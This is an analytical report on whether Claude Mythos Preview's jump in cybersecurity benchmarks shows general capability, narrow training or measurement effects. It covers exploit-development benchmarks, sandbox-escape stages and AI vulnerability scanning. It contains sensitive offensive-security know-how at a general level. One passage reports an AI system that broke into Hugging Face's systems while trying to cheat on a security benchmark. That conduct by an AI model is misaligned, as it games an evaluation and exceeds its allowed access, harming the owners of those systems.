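# Inferring general AI capability from a jump in one high-stakes domain

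## What is being inferred, and from what?

Developers test each new AI model on many kinds of task, including programming, mathematics, biology and computer security, and a typical new model does somewhat better than the last on most of them. Sometimes a model scores well above the trend of earlier models in a single area. Such a domain jump is direct evidence about the model's ability in that area. People also treat it as evidence about the model's other abilities, but this inference is much less secure, because a score in one area can rise for reasons that don't affect the others.

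Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrates the difficulty. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as general-purpose and strong across the board, but "strikingly capable" at computer security. In one test it produced working attacks on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and, as Fortune (2026) reported, gave a group of large companies and roughly 40 other organizations access for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing.

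Observers disagreed about what all this showed about the model's other abilities, and the public material did not settle the question. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported both a broad lead over Opus 4.6 and exceptional security results, but those two facts do not establish whether one explains the other.

A developer that sells a model with its dangerous security skills blocked needs to know whether the skills still available to users have improved as much. Safety policies require stronger safeguards or a new decision once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, so a jump in one domain raises the question of whether the model has crossed thresholds in others. A forecaster who attributes the jump to general progress will expect AI to transform research and other work sooner than one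 who attributes it to training in a single field.

### Three readings of a jump

On the broad reading, a domain jump mostly reflects improvement in abilities the model uses across many domains, such as sustaining a long chain of reasoning or recovering from a failed attempt, and security is just where that improvement was easiest to see. On the narrow reading, the jump mostly reflects training or tuning aimed at the domain, so a model could become far better at breaking into software while barely improving at drafting contracts. On the measurement reading, most of the jump comes from scoring, test choice, tools or spending, and the model itself has not improved as much as its score.

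These readings can all be partly true of the same jump. A developer might train a generally better model, add some security exercises, and then test it with a bigger budget than the previous model had. The dispute is over how much each factor contributes, and each reading implies different results from further tests. If the broad reading is right, scores on unrelated tasks should have risen at about the same time. If the narrow reading is right, a model with similar general ability but no security training should lag badly in security. If the measurement reading is right, the gap between the old and new models should shrink once testers give both the same tools, budget and tasks.

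Programming makes it hard to distinguish a broad gain from a narrow one. Carlini and colleagues attribute the security results to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, but critics dispute this. Better programming helps an attacker, since the target is a program and the attack usually is too, but it has no obvious benefit for contract law. General capability means an ability that raises a model's scores on many different kinds of task at once. A gain confined to code and closely related tasks would therefore not count as general, even if nobody had aimed the training at security. Only tests on tasks far removed from programming can distinguish a general gain from one confined to code.

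The problem also arises outside security. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of the successor models, describes a biology task in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier. Anthropic's newest models beat specialized systems built for protein work, and the company says it had not explicitly trained them for the task. Their success might be due to general reasoning, other biology training, or the task being easy. On the last possibility, Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

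### How a model comes by its abilities

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. It picks up most of its knowledge at this stage, including whatever the collection contains about security. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn that predictor into a useful assistant, from showing it good answers to having it practice tasks. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A developer can test successive checkpoints to see when an ability appeared, and can build more than one product on the same checkpoint.

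Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks is a form of post-training that is especially relevant here. The model attempts a problem and receives a reward when an automatic check confirms success, for instance when a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. The method works best where checking is easy and reliable, as it is in parts of security. Carlini and colleagues point out that a standard tool, Address Sanitizer, cleanly separates real memory errors from imagined ones; when Opus 4.6 reported 112 bugs in Firefox, all of them were real. A developer that wanted to train a model on security in this way would already have many of the tools it needed. The narrow reading is therefore possible in principle, but this doesn't establish whether Anthropic trained a model this way.

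"Security" also covers at least two skills, vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into unauthorized access or control. A model can succeed at the first and fail at the second. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a functioning attack. Mythos Preview also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on shared hardware, but tried and failed to build a working exploit for it.

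Some tests measure both skills. In Anthropic's exercise on OSS-Fuzz, a collection of open-source projects, testers grade the worst crash a model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to a complete takeover of what the program does next. A model that is good at discovery can cause many low-tier crashes without ever achieving a takeover, so a total count of crashes and a count of takeovers may give quite different impressions of the same model.

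### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A rough way to think about the result in any one domain is as a sum:

domain score = general capability + domain-specific skill + elicitation + measurement error

On the broad reading, most of a jump comes from the first term; on the narrow reading, from the second; and on the measurement reading, from the last two. Domain-specific skill helps in the domain but not much elsewhere, such as knowing the tricks attackers use to get around an operating system's memory protections.

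Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that testers use to draw out what a model can do, and it can have a large effect on the results. To hunt for unknown flaws, Carlini and colleagues placed Mythos Preview in an isolated copy of each project with a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then set many copies to work on different files, starting with the most promising, and had a final copy filter out trivial reports. They ran this procedure about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, cost less than $50. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so a tester who paid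 for only a handful would probably have missed it and rated the same model lower.

Measurement error includes chance. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, a product page for a later model, gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for that model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 3.5 to 5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of scientific work. A lead of two or three points on such tests is weak evidence by itself that one model is better.

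Other errors push scores in a consistent direction, so averaging over more runs does not remove them. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched on, and whenever these were triggered on a security task, the older Opus 4.8 completed it instead, so part of the published result reflects Opus 4.8. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks run by the software company Zapier, there was no substitute model, and every intervention counted as a failure. According to a footnote to the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, each laboratory's score on CyScenarioBench, a security test, is based on its own set of tasks. The scores of 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber therefore come from different sets of tasks.

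A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the security benchmarks they relied on, so they turned to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are previously unknown flaws. This also avoided another weakness of the older tests, where a model could reproduce a published flaw by remembering it from its training text. But zero-days are hard to use as a measure because no one knows how many flaws a program contains. The result is a count with no known maximum, and it rises with the number of runs.

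Suppose one model solves 30 percent of a set of security tasks and its successor solves 60 percent. General capability might account for 20 points of the rise, security skill for 5 and a bigger budget for 5. Or general capability might account for 5 and security skill for 20, with the budget still adding 5. The two scores would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to work out the split. Comparisons that hold some of these factors constant can help. Running one model twice with different budgets changes only the elicitation. Two models of about equal general capability, one trained on security and the other not, should differ mainly in domain-specific skill, provided testers treat them alike.

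The sum is a simplification because its terms interact. A thousand attempts help a great deal if a model succeeds once in a few hundred tries, but not if it cannot do the task at all. How much of a result to attribute to the budget therefore depends on the model.

### The models

Anthropic's 2026 releases are useful because some of the models are similar in general capability, yet the company has made different statements about their security training. Most of the launch dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The dates for Mythos Preview, Opus 5.5 and the two 5.2 models come from Carlini and colleagues and from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

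| Launch in 2026 | Model | Access at launch | Place in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | General | Baseline for the April security results |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | The model with the domain jump |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | General | Less broadly capable than Mythos Preview; Anthropic experimented with reducing its security abilities in training |
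| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | General | Anthropic says it avoided training on security tasks |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable general, Mythos selected partners | Same weights, different safeguards |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | General | Close to Fable 5 in general ability; Anthropic says it avoided training on security tasks |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Fable general, Mythos vetted organizations | Same weights, different safeguards |
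| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | General | At the level of Fable 5.1 on most work |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Fable general, Mythos vetted organizations | Same weights, different safeguards |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model sold with different safeguards. Anthropic placed classifiers around Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. At launch, they passed any request they flagged in security, biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs with some of those safeguards lifted. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes the 5.1 pair in the same terms. When a Fable model does worse than its Mythos counterpart on a security test, the result is therefore evidence about the safeguards, not the weights. Outside the blocked areas, the gap can be tiny. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3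 percent. Anthropic attributes the difference to interventions by the safeguards, though it is well inside the standard error the company gave for earlier models on that test.

The most informative comparison is between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* places Opus 5 close to Fable 5, and so to Mythos 5, in general ability. It also says the company intentionally kept security tasks out of Opus 5's training, as it had with Opus 4.8. The comparison is therefore close to the experiment one would want, since general capability is roughly equal and domain-specific training differs. It is not a clean experiment, because outsiders have only Anthropic's word for what went into the training, and the models may differ in other ways that the company has not described.

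Version numbers and launch dates don't reliably rank models by ability. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and is the weaker model. Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5, at half the price, and is slightly weaker overall. Carlini and colleagues had already been testing Mythos Preview for about a month when Anthropic announced it. A trend line through launch dates mixes progress in training with decisions about what to sell and when, and this affects any claim that a model is above the trend.

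## Was the jump in security real?

The first thing to test is whether the jump is an artifact of how it was measured, because if it is, there is little left for general ability or security training to explain. Anthropic's Firefox result can't settle this alone, because Anthropic was testing its own product on one program. Tests that other people built are stronger evidence.

### Fifteen benchmarks on one scale

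The broadest check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combined scores from about fifteen security benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, a security-only version of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model a single score fitted from its results on many benchmarks. The group then compared each model with a straight-line trend running from early 2025. In April, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend would have reached around November, which put it about 7 months ahead, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

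Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably above the trend. The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

Much of the improvement appeared in four sets of tests. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether a model can turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. SCONE-Bench uses financial programs from the Ethereum blockchain. The fourth set is simulated networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench and, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the partner program, supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym. AISI's results therefore deserve extra weight.

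Epoch AI used scores published by others, some of them read off charts, and the scoring rules vary. Most of the benchmarks measure how often a single attempt succeeds, while OpenAI's simulated networks give a model credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds. These differences have a limited effect as long as each benchmark applies the same rule to every model. Comparing models from one company avoids some of these problems. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Anthropic reports 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8, which it launched seven weeks later.

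### Why two unequal models looked alike

Many observers nevertheless thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at security as Mythos Preview, and they had data to support this. But some of the data came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that outside testers had used before the launch. Epoch AI found that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Project Glasswing's partners received in April was much stronger.

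AISI tested both versions on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack without help. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the early checkpoint, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (short fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

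| Model | The Last Ones: complete attacks | Cooling Tower: complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

A comparison of GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint would have shown a tie. The newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, and no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Ten attempts is a small sample, though, and two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 and 3 by chance more than a third of the time. The gap is convincing because the newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower and several unrelated benchmarks.

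The change between checkpoints is also hard to explain as a measurement effect. AISI gave both versions the same networks and the same maximum budget, so the results probably improved because the model itself had. As AISI points out, a developer can change what the best models can do without releasing a new one. Reports of scores should therefore name the checkpoint as well as the model.

These results are limited in scope because the model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it isn't penalized for triggering alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported that in July its GPT-5.6 Sol, working with an unreleased model, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security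 benchmark. The models combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview wasn't involved, but the incident shows that models with high scores on these tests can sometimes attack real systems, which makes it harder to dismiss the scores as artifacts of the test environment.

Saturation also hid some of the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI has a separate suite of narrower tasks, six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI removed a token limit. The suite had no harder tasks to separate them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where models are outpacing benchmarks built around isolated tasks.

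The maximum achievable score can also be well below 100 percent. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws, but its developers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of them permit the full result the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 percent as the maximum, and found that its conclusions held for any maximum of at least 50 percent. On CyberGym, which uses 1,507 historical flaws, it set the maximum at 95 percent because some descriptions were too vague, and suspected that the true figure was lower. Mythos Preview's small lead over GPT-5.5 on such a test is a poor measure of the gap between them, which was large on the newer and harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

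### The same budget for every model

A tester can create an apparent jump by letting a new model work for longer than its predecessors did. AISI avoided this when comparing the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 by running both models on The Last Ones ten times with up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Some older models had only five runs at that budget, and two of the oldest stopped at 10 million tokens. AISI plots steps completed against tokens used, so readers can compare models at the same token count.

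The size of the shared budget also affects the measured gap between models. The Decoder reports that the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, while those for the newest models climb steeply past a million tokens. Two models given the same budget can therefore look similar when it is small and far apart when it is large. No single budget gives the "true" gap. A company worried about well-funded attackers would care about the large budget, while one worried about casual misuse might care more about the small one.

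AISI deliberately limits models to a small budget of 2.5 million tokens when it measures its long-term trend. It estimates how long a task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on the time human experts need. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the trend. Extra tokens can't explain that result, because the budget is capped and the cap holds back recent models the most. The exact size of the lead is uncertain because the suite has so few long tasks, and AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

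Allowing repeated attempts is another way to spend more on a test. Suppose GPT-5.5's true success rate on The Last Ones is 30 percent and its attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.7ⁿ. For three attempts that is 66 percent, slightly above the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's 60 percent on single attempts. A tester who gave GPT-5.5 three tries for every one by Mythos Preview would conclude that the models were equally good, and one who gave Mythos Preview the extra tries would greatly exaggerate the gap.

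Measurement problems seem to have hidden more of the jump in exploit development than they created. The early checkpoint, the saturated tests and the small token budgets all made Mythos Preview look closer to other models than it was. Its exact lead is uncertain, but measurement problems do not explain most of it.

### Finding flaws is harder to measure

Most of these tests measure exploit development. The case for a comparable jump in vulnerability discovery is weaker, partly because, as Epoch AI notes, there is no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The closest test is Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz exercise, which also rewards exploitation. Mythos Preview caused at least a basic crash in 76.7 percent of cases, against 61.5 percent for Opus 4.8. That lead is clear but much smaller than the 181-to-two gap in the Firefox test.

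Epoch AI instead examined public records of vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations. The number rated high or critical was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, and Epoch AI expected it to continue because vulnerabilities often enter public records some time after they are discovered.

Spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time, so the number found can't show how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a defensive program called Daybreak. If companies suddenly run a model across all their code, they will probably find many more flaws even if the model is no better than the last one.

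In Firefox's case, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the tools around it. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, which makes the browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla had also built a system around the model that let it write and run tests to check each finding, according to The Decoder. Mozilla fixed 423 security issues in April, compared with a previous record of 76 in March. Neither comparison holds the number of runs constant, so some of the increase may reflect more searching or better tools. Still, a tenfold difference is large enough that the model probably contributed.

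Anthropic says in the same update that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that these models are less effective at exploiting them.

### One scan of curl

The data-transfer tool curl is a useful test because other AI systems had already searched its code. Stenberg (2026), the project's lead developer, describes what happened in *curl up 2026 summary*. He had no direct access to Mythos Preview, but someone who did used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

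Earlier scans of curl with other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems, and called the hype "primarily marketing." He also acknowledged that the earlier tools had run when the easier bugs were still there to find, and that curl was only one project.

Epoch AI inferred that previous models seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview could otherwise have found. That may be true of this scan, but there were more flaws to find. By the end of May curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting its next release, and by November Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted 81 for the year so far. Some may have been in code that curl's developers added after the scan. But Mythos Preview missed flaws that other people later found with other AI tools, so a lack of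 remaining flaws can't fully explain its low count.

This is evidence against a dramatic leap in discovery, but one scan of unknown cost isn't enough to predict what the model would find with more attempts. AISI's results improved with larger budgets, and the same could easily be true here.

### Could cheap models have found the same bugs?

Two security companies, AISLE and Semgrep, tried to test more directly whether existing models could have made Anthropic's showcased discoveries. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities and can work with many different models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-scanning software.

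In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave eight inexpensive models the code containing two of the flaws, a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. All eight recognized the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight fully worked out how it arose.

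Critics replied that Fort had already done the hardest part. He had isolated the relevant function, explained its context and in some cases hinted at what to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole projects. Fort had listed this limitation himself and called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But he argued that a good system would narrow the search in a similar way before the model looked at the code.

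A reader then found that one of the small models also reported a vulnerability in FreeBSD's repaired code. When Fort tested this systematically, only one model correctly called the repaired code safe in all three runs, and three called it vulnerable every time. A model that called all code vulnerable would have passed the original FreeBSD test, so the perfect score was less impressive than it looked.

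Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test with the opposite result. The company gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. It repeated this eight times per model. None gave a completely correct answer. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. On FreeBSD, it identified the right function seven times, but only after first blaming something else.

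When Semgrep then supplied just the relevant function, the results improved greatly. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all recognized the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 gave one full answer and seven partial ones, but Gemini still missed the flaw every time. The comparison supports the critics' point that isolating the code had made AISLE's task far easier. It also gives AISLE some support. Semgrep, which has a commercial interest because it sells conventional software for narrowing the search, concluded that using such software first works better than showing a model the whole file.

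However, Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview, and it did far fewer runs than the thousand or so Anthropic did on OpenBSD. Mythos Preview might also have missed the flaw in eight attempts with a simple prompt. Semgrep showed that older models don't find these flaws easily, but not that Mythos Preview finds them more easily on the same budget.

Fort had answered the objection about isolated code a few days before Semgrep published. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that gives a cheap model every file in a project, one at a time, and then has the model review its own findings in several rounds. Fort tried six models three times each on the full file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Two found the flaw every time, three found it twice and one found it once. Five of the six also never flagged the repaired version, a large improvement on the earlier test.

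He then ran the scanner on all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, and it flagged hundreds of possible flaws. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of other AI tools and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The experiments cost under $100 in total.

This is a good answer for the easier of the two flaws. Fort does not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw, which most of the models had failed on even when given the right code. He also concedes that the scanner would probably miss most of the vulnerabilities AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner's results also vary from run to run. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar repeated the FreeBSD search on about 50 files with two open models. Both appeared to miss the flaw at first, but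 a second run gave a different result.

AISLE has since made a bolder claim for its full commercial system. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts five vulnerabilities credited to AISLE in OpenSSL's April release and one to Anthropic. That comparison covers the two companies' tools, staff and budgets as well as the models. A cheap model and a well-designed system do seem to be enough for straightforward flaws, but none of these tests compares Mythos Preview with an older model on subtle flaws using the same code and budget.

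### Fewer false alarms

If Mythos Preview did get better at discovering flaws, Epoch AI thinks it probably did so by producing fewer false positives and better judging which flaws are serious. Skill at exploitation would help with both, because a working attack is good evidence that a flaw is real. This could matter a great deal, since people have limited time to check the findings.

The available figures support the claim about false positives better than the claim about severity. By May, reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in open-source projects. Anthropic reports that 90.6 percent were real, but that only 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating. The first figure slightly overstates the share that were new discoveries, because it includes duplicates and findings that maintainers decided not to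 fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

Software maintainers have been more skeptical about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers called 51.3 percent high or critical. In November, a separate Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl, which accepted five and judged another 36 to be real bugs but not security problems. Stenberg did not know which model the service used, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

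Raw totals are even less informative. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. It had just lowered some of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates. Anthropic gives no comparable false positive rate for an earlier model searching the same code, so these figures show that the tool was productive but not how much of its skill at finding flaws was new.

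## Can a small general gain look like a leap in one domain?

The large jump in exploit development may have come from a much smaller change in the model. A working attack takes many steps, and a mistake at almost any of them can ruin it. On tasks like this, a slight improvement at every step can greatly increase the share of attempts that succeed.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a model gets each of a task's *n* steps right with probability *p*. It then completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. With *n* = 32, the number of steps in AISI's simulated corporate network, a model that is right 95 percent of the time at each step completes about 19 percent of its attempts. At 98 percent per step, it completes about 52 percent. A test of single steps would show a gain of three points, which few people would notice, while success on the full task would nearly triple.

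The size of the effect depends on where the model starts.

| Success per step | 8-step task | 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 43% | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |
| 98% | 85% | 52% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80 to 90 percent barely changes the success rate on the 32-step task. A developer could improve its models steadily and see almost no change on a long task, then a leap, then little change again as scores approached the maximum. The score after the leap would be well above the trend line through earlier models' scores, even if nothing unusual had happened in training.

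In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solved the formula for the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a success rate of one half, that is about 14 steps at 95 percent accuracy per step, 34 at 98 percent and 69 at 99 percent.

They also tested models on a task that needs no special knowledge. The model gets a list of words, each with a number attached, and must keep a running total as new words arrive. Most models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer. In a related test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. By the formula, GPT-5 makes roughly one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in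 1,900, a difference too small for a short test to detect.

### Mistakes and recovery

The formula assumes that all steps are equally reliable and independent, and that a single mistake ends the attempt. None of these assumptions holds for real models. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into a model's history, the model made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, so training in extended reasoning can improve performance on long tasks by more than the formula predicts.

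Models can also notice and repair their mistakes. If a model repairs a fraction *r* of them, its effective success rate per step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, which is 0.98 when *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.6. If its predecessor made as many mistakes but repaired none, the success rate on the 32-step task would rise from 19 percent to 52 percent between the two models. But the gap shrinks when both models can recover. With one independent retry at each step, the 95 percent and 98 percent models would finish 92 and 99 percent of their attempts.

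AI agents seem to have plenty of room to get better at recovering from errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude examine 95 failed runs by systems of cooperating AI agents. In 72 percent, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so we can't tell from it how often agents recover. But the results suggest that a model could improve on many long tasks without learning anything new about their subject.

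Inferring the reliability of each step from an overall score is risky. A model that completes 52 percent of a set of 32-step tasks might be 98 percent reliable at every step, or it might always solve the easier half and never the rest. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant failure rate throughout a task, so that doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. Ord later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish that the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at each task help to distinguish the two explanations, but only under further assumptions.

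### Partial and complete attacks

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records partial progress as well as complete attacks. The model receives the vulnerable code and the patch that fixes it, and has 300 turns to build an attack. A turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool.

Software checks for 16 achievements, from running the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. In between, the model has to trigger the bug, gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox and escape from the sandbox, which is a walled-off region of memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects. For the more advanced achievements, the model must pass three rounds, each with new random values, so it can't succeed by copying a memory address from a published attack.

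Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for two other models that differ greatly in their ability to complete an attack.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average achievements per attempt, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.80 | 1.9 |
| Full exploits | 2 | 132 | 66 |

The averages come from a version of the test that prompts the model to continue if it stops early, while the full exploits come from both that version and the plain one. This difference matters little for the comparison, since the prompting raised Opus 5's average only from 9.62 to 10.14. Assuming five attempts per bug in each version, Opus 4.8 produced full exploits in about 0.5 percent of its attempts and Mythos 5 in about 32 percent. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on its security tests.

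An equal improvement at every step would produce a much smaller rise in full exploits than the 66-fold one observed. If the 16 achievements were a chain of equally hard steps, an average of 5.56 achievements would imply about 86 percent success per step and full exploits in 9 percent of attempts. An average of 10.80 would imply about 95 percent success per step and full exploits in 46 percent of attempts, a fivefold rise. The calculation is rough, because the achievements are not a strict chain and some may not apply to every bug, but it suggests that much of the gain came at a few difficult steps.

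Lee and Brumley's results show where earlier models had difficulty. The table counts the bugs on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts, without coaching.

| Stage | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained control inside the sandbox | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Escaped the sandbox | 0 | 2 | 21 |
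| Ran the attacker's code | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Mythos Preview did better at every stage after the first, most notably at escaping the sandbox. It escaped on 21 of the 35 bugs where it reached that stage, compared with none of 12 for Opus 4.7 and 2 of 13 for GPT-5.5. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this step a "capability cliff." Anthropic tested its own models, and Lee and Brumley verified the results.

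The escape may be a long chain of steps in which small gains compound. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it could usually read and write memory inside the sandbox by turn 60, but it didn't run the attacker's code until somewhere between turns 110 and 200. Or the escape may depend on specific knowledge of V8 that security training could supply. ExploitBench doesn't score all the smaller steps, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

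Running out of turns is a less likely explanation, since Lee and Brumley found that failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. Coaching doesn't explain much either. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but it escaped on only one. GPT-5.5 did achieve one full exploit with OpenAI's own command-line tool.

Anthropic's Firefox test shows a similar pattern. Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 68.8 percent of attempts and produced a full exploit in 8.8 percent. For Mythos 5, the figures were 90.0 and 88.4 percent. Opus 4.8 therefore produced a full exploit in about one in eight of the attempts where it made progress, while Mythos 5 did so in nearly all of its own.

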